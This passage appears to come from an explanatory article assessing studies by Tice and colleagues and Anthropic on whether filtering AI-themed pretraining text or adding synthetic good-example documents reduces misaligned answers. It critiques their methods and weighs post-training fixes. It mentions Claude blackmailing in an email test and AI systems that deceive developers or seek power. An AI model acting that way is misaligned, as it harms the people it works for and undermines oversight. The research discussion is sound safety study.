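Some models also favoured whichever option came first. The researchers asked every question in both orders, so a model that always chose the first option would score exactly 50%. The unfiltered model had the strongest bias of this kind, which would push its score upwards. For most prompt formats, the models chose the first option between 40% and 60% of the time. A model would reach 60% if a fifth of its answers depended only on position and the rest had no such bias. If the unfiltered model otherwise behaved like the filtered one, its score would be:

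0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 31% ≈ 35%

So this bias could plausibly explain about four of the 14 points between the two models, but probably not all of them.

The filter is also too broad to show which text was responsible. It removed news about AI companies, technical articles on machine learning and discussions of military ethics along with stories about murderous robots. Its list included "transformer", so it may well have removed articles about electrical equipment. Much of the removed text was neutral, so the 14-point drop can't be attributed to the removal of fiction, or even of negative text about AI. A control that removed the same amount of unrelated text would have shown how much of the drop came from removing text about AI.

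Removing so much text may have left the model with a vague idea of what an AI is. On personality tests, the filtered model's answers were closer to random guessing, and it scored higher than the unfiltered model on traits such as psychopathy. Tice and colleagues think it had a poor understanding of how an AI system should behave. These results are strange for a supposedly better-behaved model, and they suggest that the main test measures only part of what filtering changed.

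The researchers generated the documents with good examples from the article questions, so the drop from 45% to 9% comes partly from training on near-copies of the test. The drop from 40% to 6% on held-out questions is better evidence, although those questions came from the same language model and had the same format.

The comparison after post-training also has a weak baseline. Under the same system prompt, the published OLMo 2 7B chose the misaligned answer 8% of the time and OLMo 3 7B 13% of the time, though neither was trained on the synthetic documents. Both had far more pretraining and fuller post-training than Tice and colleagues' models. Good examples in pretraining may therefore be one of several ways to reach a low score, and they might add little to a model whose post-training already works well. The safety data in their post-training dealt mostly with harmful requests and toxic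 language, and hardly at all with an AI that deceives its developers or seeks power.

Choosing an answer to a written question is also much easier than running a company's email account, and models of this size can't handle long tasks with tools. The experiment can't show whether filtering would have stopped Claude from blackmailing anyone.

### Adding good examples or removing bad ones

For this kind of behaviour, adding good examples looks like a better use of effort than filtering. A developer doesn't have to find every harmful story in trillions of tokens or decide whether to remove a novel about a dangerous computer. Tice and colleagues spent roughly $500 producing about a billion tokens of synthetic documents. Adding 500 million tokens of good examples only in a final stage gave a rate of 9% after post-training, the same as adding them throughout, so a developer can improve an existing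 model without repeating pretraining.

Average scores on seven standard tests of general ability fell from 49% to between 45% and 47% with good examples, and to 48% with filtering alone. Some of this drop may be due to chance, but scores on two of the reasoning tests fell by 11 points in the model that had good examples throughout.

The kind of example also matters, though the two teams got different results with fiction. Tice and colleagues found fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful AI companion, much less effective than short documents about specific high-stakes decisions. Anthropic got a clear improvement from stories. Its models were far more capable and may generalise better from a character's behaviour in an unrelated plot. Its stories also described the AI's reasons in detail, whereas the AI in Tice and colleagues' fiction was often a minor character.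 Nobody has tried both sets of stories on the same model.

In Claude's case, post-training was a good stage at which to correct the behaviour, even if it came from pretraining. Training on three million tokens of carefully written advice almost eliminated misconduct in the three tests, and Anthropic could add this advice without changing the pretraining data. Documents about the constitution are a useful supplement, especially for situations that nobody thought to include in the safety data.

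It is still unknown whether science fiction taught Claude to blackmail. To find out, a developer would have to pretrain two models capable of taking the email test, one with stories about dangerous AI removed from its training data and the other with an equal amount of other fiction removed. If both then had the same post-training and the first blackmailed less, the stories would be a cause.
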